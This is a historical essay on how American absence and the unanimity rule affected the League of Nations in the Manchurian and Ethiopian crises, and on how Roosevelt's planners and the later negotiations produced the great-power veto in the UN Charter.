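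After the vote of 15 October, the American consul Prentiss Gilbert took a seat at the Council table. His instructions were to speak only about applying the Kellogg-Briand Pact and to stay silent while the Council acted under the Covenant. The Spectator (1931) treated this restriction as minor, because members had found a way to add American influence to the League's at any moment. The immediate result was modest. According to the Evening Post's *Reminded of Duties* (1931), the Council members who had signed the Pact met Gilbert and agreed that their governments would remind China and Japan of their obligations under it.

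Stimson's telegrams from September, reprinted on a forum in *90 years ago today* (2021), suggest that an American vote would not have made the Council much bolder. Stimson believed that Japan's civilian ministers opposed the army's action, and he wanted to support them, so he was wary of the League imposing a commission on Japan. He suggested that the two parties help appoint the commission's members, and the League adopted the idea for a time. He also wanted the League to deal with the dispute through its own procedures before the United States considered acting under other treaties.

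Stimson's preference for letting the Council act first may have been a product of non-membership, since a government with a seat on the Council could not have waited for it to act. But his caution about Japan did not depend on whether the United States was a member. In October 1931, Japan's vote would still have blocked the deadline if an American delegate had voted with the other thirteen. Membership would have helped over Manchuria only if it had made the United States more willing to cut off trade or risk a war, and in 1931 Stimson was proposing neither.

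### How members imposed sanctions on Italy

The League went further against Italy. In December 1934 Italian and Ethiopian troops fought at Walwal, a group of wells that both countries claimed. Ethiopia asked for arbitration and brought the matter to the Council in January. The Council postponed the discussion so that the two governments could negotiate. Meanwhile, Italy shipped soldiers and equipment to its East African colonies, and it invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935.

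The League then moved quickly. According to *Documents Relating to the Italo-Ethiopian Conflict* (1936), by Canada's Secretary of State for External Affairs, the Council adopted a report on responsibility for the fighting on 7 October. Three days later the members of the Assembly concurred in it, with Italy, Austria and Hungary dissenting. *A History of Early Twentieth Century Ethiopia* gives a slightly different count, with Italy alone voting against the finding and Austria, Hungary and Albania abstaining.

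The members that opposed sanctions against Italy could not stop the others. Each member decided for itself whether Italy had broken the Covenant, and any member that decided it had was obliged to cut off trade. The Assembly only recommended that members form a committee to coordinate their measures, and its practice did not require recommendations to be unanimous. The committee then made proposals for governments to carry out under their own laws. Italy held a permanent seat on the Council throughout, but it could not use its vote there to block the sanctions.

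The sanctions began on 18 November, and nearly all members applied them, according to the economic historian Ristuccia's *1935 Sanctions Against Italy*. They covered arms, loans to Italy, imports from Italy, and exports of certain goods useful in war. The export ban included only goods exported mainly by League members. It left out oil, steel, pig iron, copper and cotton on the ground that Italy could buy them elsewhere, notably from the United States, so American absence shaped the sanctions before anyone had tested them.

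The League's own members also left gaps in the sanctions against Italy. Ristuccia names eight that opposed them, including Austria, Hungary, Switzerland and Venezuela. France applied the sanctions but sold Italy much of what they did not cover. *Why France Opposes Oil Sanctions*, a December 1935 press report on Papers Past, describes a jump in French petrol exports to Italy and record exports of scrap iron.

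Germany was the state that mattered for coal. Ristuccia estimates that Italy would normally have needed about 11 million tonnes between November 1935 and June 1936. Railway stocks, Italian mines and actual German deliveries came to about 8.6 million. Industry needed only 6.4 million, and most of the remaining demand was for heating. A League embargo on coal would therefore have meant colder homes, with little effect on arms factories. American compliance would not have changed this as long as Germany kept delivering.

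### American oil and the League's hesitation

Before the crisis, the United States supplied little of Italy's fuel. The table uses the monthly figures that Ristuccia took from Italian trade statistics, and its totals are sums of those figures.

| Product | American sales to Italy, July 1934 to June 1935 (thousand tonnes) | American share of Italy's imports in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| Residual oil | 54.8 | 1 to 9% |
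| Lubricants | 52.9 | 59 to 90% |
| Petrol | 23.8 | 2 to 12% |
| Fuel oil | 15.4 | 3 to 19% |
| Crude oil | 11.4 | None, except 59% in August 1934 |

These sales come to about 158,000 tonnes. League experts put Italy's petroleum consumption in 1935 at 3.5 million tonnes, so the United States probably supplied around 5%, though customs statistics missed some fuel for ships and the navy. Italy depended on American suppliers only for lubricants. However, American companies could have undermined an embargo by selling Italy far more petroleum if League members stopped.

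In *The Consul at Geneva (Gilbert) to the Secretary of State*, Gilbert reported the League experts' finding that American oil exports to Italy had shown "a very large increase" in recent months. Rising prices encouraged the trade. Ristuccia's index of Italian oil prices rose by about 41% between June and November 1935, partly because buyers expected an embargo. Felice Guarneri, Italy's trade minister, recalled that all the large oil companies operating in Italy had promised to keep supplying it on normal payment terms, whatever the League decided.

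Franklin Roosevelt's administration tried to limit this trade but had little legal power over it. The Neutrality Act that Congress passed in August 1935 required an embargo on arms but did not cover oil. Roosevelt warned American shippers that they traded with either side at their own risk. The Spectator (1935) reported that Secretary of State Cordell Hull had added oil, copper and lorries to the goods he described as war commodities, and that Interior Secretary Harold Ickes was appealing to exporters to limit their sales.

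London and Washington each had reasons to wait for the other. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, had once said he would not commit himself to extreme sanctions until he knew what the United States would do, according to a press summary in Papers Past. Hull had repeatedly indicated that his government would do nothing to hinder an oil embargo, and the League's failure to impose one in December caused "intense irritation" in Washington, according to *The Oil Embargo*, also in Papers Past. That report came from a newspaper correspondent relaying the views of the French Foreign Office, so it is weak evidence of what Roosevelt thought.

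The League's experts concluded in February 1936 that an embargo by the League's members alone would only make oil harder and more expensive for Italy to buy. The embargo would work if the United States also limited its exports to their level before 1935, but even then it would need about three to three and a half months to take full effect. Supporters of the embargo in Parliament pointed out that the Americans would have to do little. One of them said, according to Hansard, that the United States would not have to reduce its normal sales, only refrain from profiteering.

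Congress did not provide for even that much. The neutrality legislation of early 1936 mentioned neither oil nor a limit on exports. Papers Past's *America and Oil Sanctions* quotes one newspaper's conclusion that the League's decision now depended on Washington's, and the *Manchester Guardian*'s view that a League embargo would strengthen those Americans who did not want to supply an unjust war. The *Guardian*'s argument was plausible, but it required League members to bear the cost of an embargo first and hope that Congress would follow.

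### The Hoare-Laval plan

Britain had another reason to hesitate. In December 1935 the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French premier, Pierre Laval, agreed on a plan that would have ended Italy's war in Ethiopia by giving Italy much of the country. *Anglo-French Diplomacy, and the Initial Italo-Ethiopian Campaign of 1935-6* explains the plan as an attempt to avoid the need for an oil sanction, which neither foreign ministry wanted. The French press published the terms, the British public was outraged, and Hoare resigned.

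In his resignation speech (Hansard, 1935), Hoare said he believed that an oil embargo might end the war if the states outside the League played an effective part in it. He thought its potential effectiveness also made it dangerous, because reports from all sides had warned that Italy would treat it as an act of war. He denied that Britain feared Italy, but he feared a war in which one power acted without full support from the others, which he thought would "almost inevitably" break up the League, as reported in Papers Past's *Paris Peace Proposals*.

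Hoare had just resigned over the plan, so he had good reason to present his choice as forced. But if he was sincere, American cooperation over oil would have eased one of Britain's worries and worsened the other, which was that an embargo would start a war. By his reasoning, American help made war more likely because it made the embargo more likely to hurt Italy. Removing that worry would also have required an American promise of military support, which no one expected of Congress.

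The British cabinet was late to support an oil sanction. The new foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the dominions' high commissioners of its support on 29 February 1936. *Letter from John W. Dulanty to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)* (1936) records that Dulanty, the Irish high commissioner, asked whether the effect in the United States was a matter of conjecture. Eden agreed that it was, and he had no definite information about France's position either. A Foreign Office official who joined the meeting reported that Mexico and Russia, both oil exporters, strongly favoured the embargo. The British government also hoped to recover some of the American goodwill it had lost through the Hoare-Laval plan. Ristuccia reports that opposition within the British and French cabinets then blocked the proposal. On 7 March Germany sent troops into the Rhineland, which gave France a more urgent concern. Italian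 troops entered Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, on 5 May, and in July the League decided to end the sanctions.

### Whether an oil embargo would have worked

Walters thought the Italians, who were fighting with planes, tanks and lorries, would have had "no choice but to retreat" without oil. Mussolini seemed to confirm this in 1938 when, according to Hitler's interpreter, he told Hitler that oil sanctions would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia "within a week".

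The estimates of Italian oil stocks make that hard to believe. The League's experts thought that Italy had 700,000 to 800,000 tonnes in December 1935 and was using 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes a month in the theatre of war. If the army had priority, it could have fought for about two years on those stocks. An embargo might have damaged the Italian economy until the government gave up, but it would not have stopped the army before it reached Addis Ababa. An earlier embargo might have caught Italy with smaller reserves, since months of open debate gave it time to build them up.

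Ristuccia tried to estimate the economic damage. His working paper modelled Italy's demand for crude oil and asked what would have happened if the United States had kept its sales at "peacetime levels". The answer depended heavily on what that phrase meant:

- If it meant the highest month on record, about 11,400 tonnes, Italian industrial output would have fallen by 28% between March and June 1936. The government could have avoided nearly all of this by doubling the price of oil relative to other inputs.
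- If it meant the average month since 1930, about 2,000 tonnes, industry would have come close to collapse.

He concluded that the League could have forced Italy to back down only with full American participation. The model is not very convincing, however, because it puts Italy's demand for crude at 8,400 tonnes in April, 31,656 in May and zero in June, and because it covers only a small part of the oil trade. Italy imported about 220,000 tonnes of crude in 1935 but consumed some 3.5 million tonnes of petroleum, since most of its fuel arrived already refined.

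The published version, *The 1935 Sanctions against Italy* (2000), also covers refined products and finds that Italy was vulnerable to an embargo that included fuel oil and oil residues. The League could have succeeded with limited American help, provided that the United States kept its exports of each product at peacetime levels. This conclusion agrees with what the experts said in 1936 and should replace the working paper's. Such an embargo did not strictly require American membership, but League members needed some assurance that American companies would not fill the gap, and the administration could not give it.

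Britain could have closed the Suez Canal, through which Italy supplied its army, without relying on the United States. Ristuccia thinks this would probably have changed the military outcome, and he cites a historian's report that the British Admiralty expected it to force Italy to submit. When a member of Parliament proposed closing the canal in May 1936, another asked whether that would not lead to a European war (Hansard, 1936). Britain and France had ruled out closing the canal from the start for the same reason.

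### How much American absence explains

Ristuccia blames the League's failure over Ethiopia largely on Britain and France. They wanted Italy as an ally against Germany and the League as a restraint on Germany, and they lost both because they would not choose between them. He believes they could have persuaded the United States to join an oil embargo, though he calls this a personal opinion. Smith, in *Great Britain and the Abyssinian Crisis, 1935-1936*, is kinder to the British government. Using Cabinet and Foreign Office papers opened in 1967, he argues that it consciously, if reluctantly, led the League towards sanctions, which members would probably not have imposed otherwise. Some British politicians at the time blamed France. One told Parliament in April 1936 that France had refused to act when action could still have been effective (Hansard, 1936).

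Fisher and Walters are right that an open American market weakened the sanctions. It kept oil off the original list and gave every cautious government a respectable reason to delay. American membership might have helped with both problems. Even on the Senate's terms of March 1920, the United States would have kept most of the Article 16 duty to cut off trade, and Roosevelt could have cited a treaty obligation instead of only appealing to exporters.

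He would still have needed the support of Congress, which might not have agreed. In January 1935 the Senate fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to join the World Court, which carried far lighter duties than the League. The vote was 52 to 36, according to the chronology on ibiblio. Fifteen years of League membership might have changed American opinion, but they might also have produced an American government that acted like those of Britain and France, which agreed to sanctions but left out the goods that mattered, even though the Covenant bound them to do more.

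The American absence may also have had a gradual effect that is not visible in any single crisis. An essay in the *Virginia Quarterly Review* argues that the League's supporters kept it alive after the American refusal, hoping the United States would one day overcome its suspicions, and that they avoided a larger political role and concentrated on technical work for fear of offending it. If so, the United States limited the League's ambitions without holding a seat. The claim is plausible for the early years but does not fit the Council's attempts, encouraged by Stimson, to settle the Manchurian dispute.

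The unanimity rule explains less of the League's failure than is often claimed. It let Japan block a Council deadline in 1931 and may have encouraged delay while China kept its appeal under Article 11. It did not protect Japan from the Assembly's report or Italy from sanctions. Nor did a veto keep great powers in the League. Japan, Germany and Italy all had permanent seats on the Council, and all three left. Japan left after the Assembly adopted its report without counting Japan's vote, so its departure could support an argument for a wider veto. But if Japan had been able to veto the report, the League would have said even less about Manchuria.

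Their departure mattered independently of the American absence. German coal would have defeated a coal embargo on Italy, and fear of Germany made France reluctant to lose Italy's support. American membership would not have removed either problem.

Step 1 of the argument therefore needs a weaker wording than "largely because". American absence was probably a major reason the League did not try an oil embargo in 1935, and a smaller reason for its weakness over Manchuria, where the American government was as cautious as the others. In both crises the strongest members had legal means of acting that no veto could block, but they chose not to use them because they feared a war.

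## What Roosevelt's planners concluded, 1940 to 1943

The State Department set up its first committee on the postwar world in January 1940, while the League still existed and the United States was neutral. The committee's fifteen members did not expect their country to join a successor to the League. Adolf Berle, an assistant secretary of state, thought American participation in a political body like the League "probably impossible", according to Wertheim's *Instrumental Internationalism* (2019), which relies largely on the planners' own minutes and papers.

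The committee wanted to reopen trade worldwide, preferably through an economic organisation, but wanted political bodies to be regional. European states would disarm and join a continental body with an international air force. The body's executive council would decide without the unanimity that the League Council had needed. The United States would keep to its "natural and effective" sphere in the Americas.

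This early American plan would have abolished the unanimity rule on a council where no American would sit. The planners could therefore recommend it for efficiency, without asking whether the Senate would let other governments outvote the United States. They had also learned from the 1930s that any security system depended on strong states being willing to fight for it, so they had no answer if the strongest state in Europe was Nazi Germany. One committee member wrote that he had destroyed several drafts on world order because they kept becoming too specific. The committee disbanded after the German conquests of May 1940.

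### Power without a world body, 1941

Until Pearl Harbor, much of the planning took place at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private institute that worked on behalf of the State Department. The Council called the project the War and Peace Studies and later published a record of it (Council on Foreign Relations, 1946).

By the middle of 1941 the Council's planners favoured a permanent partnership between the United States and the British Commonwealth, with the United States as the senior partner and no wider organisation. George Fielding Eliot, a military commentator in the group, liked the idea because the states that held the force would have a selfish reason to use it. Raymond Leslie Buell, who ran postwar planning for the publisher of *Time* and *Fortune*, wrote in January 1942 that America could not fight for a security system that it did not control.

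Most senators in 1919 wanted the United States to be able to refuse a commitment. Buell went further and wanted it to run the system, which takes more than a veto.

Roosevelt had similar views. In August 1941 he met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, off Newfoundland to agree on a joint declaration, the Atlantic Charter. Churchill proposed that it endorse an "effective international organization". Roosevelt replaced the phrase with a "wider and permanent system of general security". According to Sumner Welles, his under secretary of state, Roosevelt also said that nothing could be more futile than reviving a body like the League's Assembly.

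The Council's planners thought the Atlantic Charter "fell like a dead duck" on Congress and the public. A group under Arthur Sweetser, who had worked in the League's Secretariat, warned the State Department that American and British policing of the seas could easily look imperialistic, even to sincere people. Less than two weeks after the Charter, the planners held their first long discussion of international organisation since the fall of France.

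### The small states lose their veto

Roosevelt approved a new State Department committee soon after Pearl Harbor. Welles led the committee, which first met in February 1942. On 7 March Welles told its political subcommittee to assume there would be an international political organisation, although the members had hardly discussed what it would look like.

The planners discussed the council's structure on 28 March. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and perhaps China or France would make the decisions. Four or five smaller states, each representing a region, would sit on the council in rotation but would no longer have the veto that the League's unanimity rule had given them. Hamilton Fish Armstrong of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted these states to have "the fullest possible sense of participation". Berle objected that the plan sounded like the League's Council and Assembly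 again. Isaiah Bowman, a geographer who had advised Wilson, replied that the great powers would keep control through an arrangement behind the scenes. Welles said that, frankly, they needed "a sop for the smaller states".

Roosevelt took longer to persuade. Through 1942 he preferred the Four Policemen, an arrangement in which the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would keep the peace by force. He did not want another League with dozens of members to satisfy. In January 1943 Welles spent two hours explaining to him how four powers could keep control inside a universal body. By March Roosevelt was proposing such a body to Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary. He told Eden that the four would make "all the more important decisions", while the smaller countries would meet about once a year and "blow off steam".

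### Two lessons about voting

James lists American absence and an excess of vetoes as separate defects of the League, and they call for different remedies. Later accounts often treat the planners' view of the League as a single lesson, that the great powers must have a veto.

The plans of 1942 and 1943 addressed both American absence from the League and the excess of vetoes. They made the great powers' membership essential and took the veto away from everyone else. A planner concerned only with American absence could have kept the Covenant's voting rule and tried again to bring the United States in. The European council of 1940 would have dealt with the excess of vetoes but left the United States out.

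The plan would therefore have given fewer states a veto than the League did, while privileging the states that kept one. The 1943 figures in the table were calculated from two State Department drafts from that year, assuming that every member votes and that none is a party to the dispute.

| Body | Seats | Votes needed for an important decision | States able to block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| League Council, from October 1936 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
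| Provisional council, draft of August 1943 | 11 | 8, including all four great powers | 4 |
| Executive Council, December 1943, first version | 7 | 5, including all four great powers | 4 |
| Executive Council, December 1943, alternative vote | 7 | 5, including three great powers | None |

The smaller states would have kept some influence as a group. In the August draft, any four of the seven elected members could have blocked a decision together, and in the first version of the December plan, the three elected members could have done so if they all acted together.

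The crises over Manchuria and Ethiopia were weaker evidence against requiring unanimity than the planners seem to have assumed. But a body meant to use force quickly could hardly have worked if 15 members each had a veto.

### Duties that would wait for a vote

In the summer of 1942 a smaller group under Welles went through the Covenant article by article. It dropped the automatic duties in Articles 10 and 16 and proposed instead that the great powers decide case by case whether a threat to peace existed and whether to respond. James Shotwell, a historian in the group, had spent years between the wars looking for a legal definition of aggression that would trigger a binding response. He now argued that identifying aggression was a political judgment that only a political body could make.

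This change mattered to the United States at least as much as the voting rule, because the senators of 1919 had objected to standing obligations that no veto could block. If members had to fight or cut off trade only after the council had decided on it, an American veto would protect the country from an unwanted war. The planners had made the same veto more valuable, because more of the members' duties now depended on a vote.

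### The drafts of August 1943

Welles sent Roosevelt a set of drafts in August 1943 (*The Acting Secretary of State to the President*). One was a protocol for a provisional United Nations council that would serve until a permanent organisation was ready. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would supply four of its eleven members. Regional groups would elect the other seven, who were supposed to represent their whole region rather than their own country.

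Decisions needed the votes of two thirds of the members present, including all four great powers. A great power could stay out of an action it disliked, without blocking the others, by announcing before the vote that it would abstain.

The great powers also helped choose the elected members, because each great power belonged to a regional group. The Far Eastern group, which had one seat, consisted of China and the Philippines.

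The protocol's entry-into-force condition addressed American absence by requiring ratification by twenty states, including all four great powers. The League had started despite the Senate's refusal to ratify, but the new organisation could not have started if the Senate or any of the other three powers had refused. This ensured that the organisation would not begin without a great power, but created a risk that it would never begin.

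The amendment clause gave the Senate less protection. An amendment proposed by the council would take effect once two thirds of the signatories had ratified it, whether or not the four great powers were among them. An American delegate could therefore have voted for an amendment that the Senate then rejected, and it could still have taken effect. Borah had complained in 1919 that membership would give one delegate too much power, and the same objection would have applied to this draft.

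Welles also enclosed a memorandum by Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department economist who did much of the drafting. In it, Pasvolsky reported the planning committees' conclusion that the organisation should be worldwide, with any regional bodies subordinate to it. James places the move to a single central body after Welles resigned that month, because Welles had preferred regional blocs. But the memorandum suggests that the planners had largely settled the question before he left.

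Roosevelt had asked for a shorter protocol and seems to have received it within days. In *The Secretary of State's Special Assistant (Pasvolsky) to the Secretary of State*, Pasvolsky lists a 14 August draft of propositions for the protocol among the papers sent to the president.

### Hull's memorandum of 29 December 1943

In December Roosevelt returned from conferences in Cairo and Tehran and asked Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, for his department's latest ideas. A drafting group had already been working for nearly two weeks, and it finished at its tenth meeting, on 23 December. Hull sent the result to the White House on 29 December. The text is in the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt*.

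The plan had an Executive Council, a General Assembly and a court. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China would hold Council seats of "indeterminate tenure", which made them permanent members in practice. The Assembly could change which countries held these seats by a two-thirds vote, but only if all the permanent members agreed, so each could veto its own removal.

The majority that the Council needed depended on what it was deciding:

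- A simple majority was enough for procedure.
- Investigating a dispute and recommending a solution took two thirds. No single great power could block either.
- Imposing terms of settlement, enforcing them, finding that a state had committed or threatened aggression, and acting against it took the agreement of all the permanent members as well.

The drafters were unsure about the last of these rules. As an alternative to unanimity, they offered a three-fourths vote of the permanent members, which meant three of the four. Welles had favoured a similar rule earlier in the year, arguing that no state, great or small, should be able to veto action against itself. The drafters then listed three options for a great power that was outvoted. The first would require it to carry out the decision anyway. The second would let a power that voted against the decision decline to take part, but not a power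 that abstained. The third would let either decline. Under the second and third options, a power that declined could not obstruct the others.

The first of these would have revived the senators' fears of 1919 in a worse form, because the other three powers, with the support of two elected members, could have ordered the United States to use force.

Even the unanimity version had a large gap, because no country, not even a great power, could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. Article 15 of the Covenant had a similar rule, but with much weaker consequences. Under Hull's plan, members would have to accept the Council's decisions on disputes as binding, and the Council could enforce them. In a dispute between the United States and Mexico, the other members could have imposed terms on Washington. The plan had no exemption for domestic matters, although the Senate had thought even the Covenant's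 exemption too weak. It also required members to submit their legal disputes to the new court and obey its rulings, although the Senate had refused in 1935 even to join the existing one.

The drafters may have meant to add protections later, since Hull described the paper as a statement of basic ideas. He told Roosevelt that they had not reached firm conclusions on "a number of crucial questions" and had presented alternatives for these. One question was whether the Council should have any members besides the four great powers.

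Hull was more definite about the plan's assumptions, which were that the four powers would keep the peace with each other and with everyone else, and that each would keep enough forces and be willing to use them against any aggressor. Roosevelt had made much the same point in a radio talk on 24 December, saying that no aggressor could start another world war as long as the four "stick together". James suggests that this might have implied vetoes, but it might equally have implied that nobody would need one. The choice between unanimity and a three-fourths majority mattered only if the four fell out, and in that case the plan's first assumption would already have failed.

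On 3 February 1944 Roosevelt discussed the paper with Hull and some of his advisers, gave it his general approval and wrote "OK FDR" on it, though the alternatives were still open.

### Congress and the memory of 1919

Welles thought that failing to consult Congress, and Republicans in particular, had been one of Wilson's worst mistakes, and from the summer of 1942 he brought members of both parties into the planning. Tom Connally of Texas, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Warren Austin, a Vermont Republican, joined first. Two more senators and two representatives followed. In *Mr. Myron C. Taylor to President Roosevelt* (1943), Taylor, a former head of U.S. Steel who sat on the committee, reported that it had put off its final meeting until September because the congressional members were "occupied" on the planned dates. He had a summary ready for that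 meeting. The postponement suggests that the legislators had a real part in the planning.

The planners also worried about timing. Benjamin Cohen, a lawyer on Roosevelt's staff, wanted intensive work to begin at once so that favourable opinion could form before the armistice. Welles feared that a delay would give Americans time to turn away from international commitments. They wanted to found the organisation during the war, when public support was strongest.

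The planners were wary of linking the new international organization too closely to the peace terms. In July 1943 Britain proposed a commission to supervise the defeated countries and act as the supreme Allied authority in Europe. The memorandum that Welles sent to Roosevelt in August quotes a State Department subcommittee's objection that Americans would react badly if their government took on such long-term commitments "under the guise of making a settlement with the enemy". The memorandum does not mention Versailles, but the subcommittee almost certainly remembered that senators had had to vote on the League and the peace treaty together.

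On 21 September 1943 the House of Representatives adopted a resolution by J. William Fulbright of Arkansas favouring American participation in international machinery strong enough to keep the peace. On 5 November the Senate adopted Connally's resolution, which supported joining a general international organisation but specified that any treaty would still need the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Hull cited both resolutions as part of the basis for his December plan.

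James says that the resolutions gave Roosevelt "valuable bipartisan political cover" for the Four Policemen. They certainly helped him argue for membership, but neither dealt with how the organisation would vote, so they are not evidence that Congress demanded a veto. They also did not commit any senator to a particular treaty, and the Versailles treaty had failed even though most senators favoured it in some form.

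### Wertheim's explanation

In the usual account of these years, Americans learned from seeing the League fail without them and resolved to join its successor. Welles encouraged this reading in November 1941, when he asked at Wilson's tomb whether the world would have reached such a dire state if the United States had played its full part after 1919.

Wertheim thinks this gets the motive wrong, and that the United Nations was a means of making American leadership acceptable. In his view, the fall of France in 1940 persuaded American officials and experts that the United States should be the leading military power across as much of the world as possible. At first they thought a world organisation would get in the way, so their plans of 1941 relied on Britain alone. They changed their minds when they saw how badly the Atlantic Charter was received at home. A universal body would let Americans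 see their country's new power as the fulfilment of an old ideal, and would make other states less suspicious of it.

He has good evidence. At their March 1942 meetings, the planners decided to have an organisation before they had discussed what it would do, and they repeatedly gave American opinion as the reason. "Our very biggest problem may be at home", Bowman said, and Welles agreed. The planners also spoke openly of giving smaller states a feeling of participation without a share of control.

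Some of this evidence fits either explanation. Berle's 1940 statement that American membership was "probably impossible" was a political forecast, and someone who blamed the League's failure on American absence could have made the same one. The fear that the public would lose interest after the war came from the memory of 1919. Dropping the automatic duties left the great powers free to act as they liked, as Wertheim points out, but it also removed the articles that senators had found hardest to accept. The planners had the Senate's approval in mind when they designed the council.

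The two explanations are easier to tell apart in 1941. If the planners had thought American absence was the League's main defect, the obvious remedy would have been a League that included the United States. For most of that year they preferred a partnership with Britain, partly because they thought only that could supply enough force. In his remark about the Assembly, Roosevelt also judged such a body useless, regardless of what the Senate might accept. So Wertheim is probably right that these men wanted American leadership before they wanted a world organisation.

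But Wertheim also claims that they saw the organisation as "in no way constraining American power", and Hull's December plan is hard to reconcile with that. The plan would have denied the United States a vote in its own disputes and bound it to a court's rulings. One of its options would have let three other powers overrule the United States on the use of force. The drafters may have expected the United States always to be on the winning side, or they may have been more willing to accept limits than Welles's group had been in 1942. Wertheim's article does not settle which, because it is mostly about the earlier period.

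Both explanations make it unlikely that the veto drew a reluctant United States into the organisation. Americans were designing the body themselves, and to win over the Senate they relied mainly on consultation, timing and the removal of automatic duties. Roosevelt approved, at least in general terms, a plan in which a lone American veto was only one of the options, which is hard to reconcile with Goldstone's claim that the United States would certainly have stayed out without a veto. His approval does not show that two thirds of the Senate would have accepted the other option, which nobody had put to senators by February 1944.

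## How the veto entered the UN Charter, 1944 to 1945

Hull's plan of December 1943 left open whether a single great power could stop the Council from using force. The Charter that the Senate approved in July 1945 allowed any of five great powers to do so. James describes two popular explanations for the veto. Both are partly true, but both exaggerate how sharply the great powers disagreed over it. In one, the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin demanded the veto and Roosevelt gave way. In the other, which the journalist Edward Epstein put forward in 1995, the veto was "mainly an American invention" to satisfy the Senate.

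### What the powers agreed on

By the summer of 1944, all four powers accepted that the Council should use force only if they all agreed. Drawing on Soviet archives, Roberts (2019) reports in *A League of Their Own* that the American memorandum for that summer's talks already included this rule, so the Americans had evidently dropped the three-fourths alternative in Hull's plan. The Soviet memorandum of August included the rule too. According to James, the British and Chinese governments also favoured a veto for permanent members.

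The powers disagreed about whether a permanent member could vote on a dispute it was involved in. The Americans, British and Chinese thought it should abstain, as Hull's plan had provided, but the Soviet government wanted no exceptions to the veto. *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the Secretary of State (Pasvolsky)* (1945) records a long argument on the point between Pasvolsky and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Gromyko said that peace depended on the unity of the great powers, and that excluding one of them from a vote would damage that unity. Pasvolsky replied that no voting rule could hide a disagreement, and that smaller states' confidence in the great powers was needed too. James adds that abstaining would have hurt the Americans and the British less, because they expected to have friends on the Council and the Soviet Union did not.

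### Why the Soviet Union wanted unanimity

The League expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 (James says 1940) for invading Finland. No other state was removed for aggression, and Roberts writes that the Soviets neither forgot nor forgave the expulsion. The Soviet Union's permanent seat had not protected it, because an accused member's vote did not count. Stalin later cited the expulsion when he argued for a broad veto.

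After the sanctions against Italy failed, Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign commissar, proposed that a three-quarters vote of the League Council, rather than a unanimous one, should be enough to oblige members to impose sanctions. His government then expected to be restraining other states, but by December 1943, when its officials began planning a new organisation, they were more worried about being outvoted. Boris Shtein, who had worked with the League for years, proposed a council of only the four great powers, which would decide unanimously. Litvinov feared a hostile assembly and a bloc of Latin American states that would follow Washington. His colleague Solomon Lozovsky warned that Britain and the United States might combine against the Soviet Union after the war.

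Stalin still wanted the organisation. Roberts argues that he hoped to keep the wartime alliance together for decades to hold down Germany and Japan, and that he made real concessions to get the organisation. His diplomats accepted a permanent seat for France and agreed to give the new body economic and social functions that they would have preferred to leave to separate organisations. They never offered to give up the veto over enforcement. The Soviet government would very probably have refused a Charter without it, but Stalin never had to say so outright because no other great power proposed one.

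### Dumbarton Oaks

American, British and Soviet diplomats met from 21 August to 28 September 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. Chinese diplomats then met the Americans and British separately, because the Soviet Union was not at war with Japan and Stalin did not want to negotiate alongside China, which was.

Stettinius, Hull's under secretary, wrote in his diary that he and Alexander Cadogan of Britain had warned Gromyko that the smaller states would find it entirely unacceptable for a country to vote on its own dispute. Even so, on 13 September Gromyko rejected a compromise that the three delegations' staff had drafted. In a telegram that month, which the State Department later published, Stalin told Roosevelt that the four powers had to be unanimous "on all questions, including those which directly relate to one of these nations".

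The American delegation considered adjourning the conference. In a paper also in the State Department's collection, it asked whether it could do so without "unfortunate domestic repercussions" or harm to military cooperation with the Soviet Union. Others thought the smaller states should give way. According to a message in the same collection, these states should make concessions to Russian pride, and their insistence on equal status might do most harm to themselves. The conference ended without agreement on voting in the Security Council, and the proposals it published in October included a note that the matter was "still under consideration".

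Hull consulted senators during the talks. In September he called in two Republicans, Joseph Ball and Harold Burton, who spoke in the Senate the following week for the American plan. *World Security Organisation*, a press report on Papers Past, says that Ball was presenting Hull's views, including that the administration should be authorised to use American forces against aggression. In 1919 and 1920 the Senate's reservations had left such decisions to Congress. If Congress gave the administration more freedom, the American vote on the Council would become a more important check on the use of American troops.

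### Roosevelt's formula

At Dumbarton Oaks the Americans had argued that a party to a dispute should not vote on it at any stage. They gave up part of this position during the autumn. On 27 October Alger Hiss, a State Department official, recommended that a permanent member have no veto when the Council was trying to peacefully settle a dispute involving that member. When the Council took action, all the permanent members would have to agree, even if one of them was a party. One reason Hiss gave in his memorandum, which is in the State Department collection, was that the rule would expressly allow Washington to block any operation involving American troops that it had not approved.

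Roosevelt proposed this division to Stalin in a telegram of 5 December, according to the State Department's notes. James places the change at Yalta, two months later, and quotes the legal scholar Jennifer Trahan, who dates the first American wavering to Stalin's reply. The documents contradict both dates, since Pasvolsky told Gromyko that the division had become American policy when Roosevelt proposed it. The Americans were partly trying to satisfy Stalin, because the formula closely resembled the compromise Gromyko had rejected in September. But Hiss's reason was an American one that would have applied even if Stalin had not objected.

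Stalin refused on 27 December, though the Soviet edition of the letters, on the Marxists Internet Archive, dates his reply 26 December. He accepted most of the proposal but said that barring any permanent member from voting "at any stage" could have dire consequences for security. He added that, in theory, most of the permanent members might be excluded. He seems to have partly misread the offer, because he was discussing votes on threats to peace and on enforcement, where Roosevelt had agreed that every permanent member would keep its veto.

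Roosevelt also had doubts about the formula. Pasvolsky recorded on 8 January 1945 that the president was "still worrying" that the Council might take up a dispute between the United States and Mexico without an American vote. James reasonably treats this as evidence that American politicians saw advantages in the Soviet position. However, Roosevelt's government kept the formula, and Pasvolsky defended it to Gromyko on 11 January. Hull's plan would have allowed the Council to impose terms on the United States in such a dispute. The new formula allowed it to investigate and recommend terms, but the United States could veto their enforcement.

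### Agreement at Yalta

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin met at Yalta in February 1945. Stalin at first held to his position. By the evening of 4 February Churchill was inclined to accept it, and Eden disagreed with Churchill in front of American officials. The Americans argued that the organisation had to avoid "the charge of great power domination", in the words of a paper in the State Department collection. They presented their formula on 6 February, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted it the next day.

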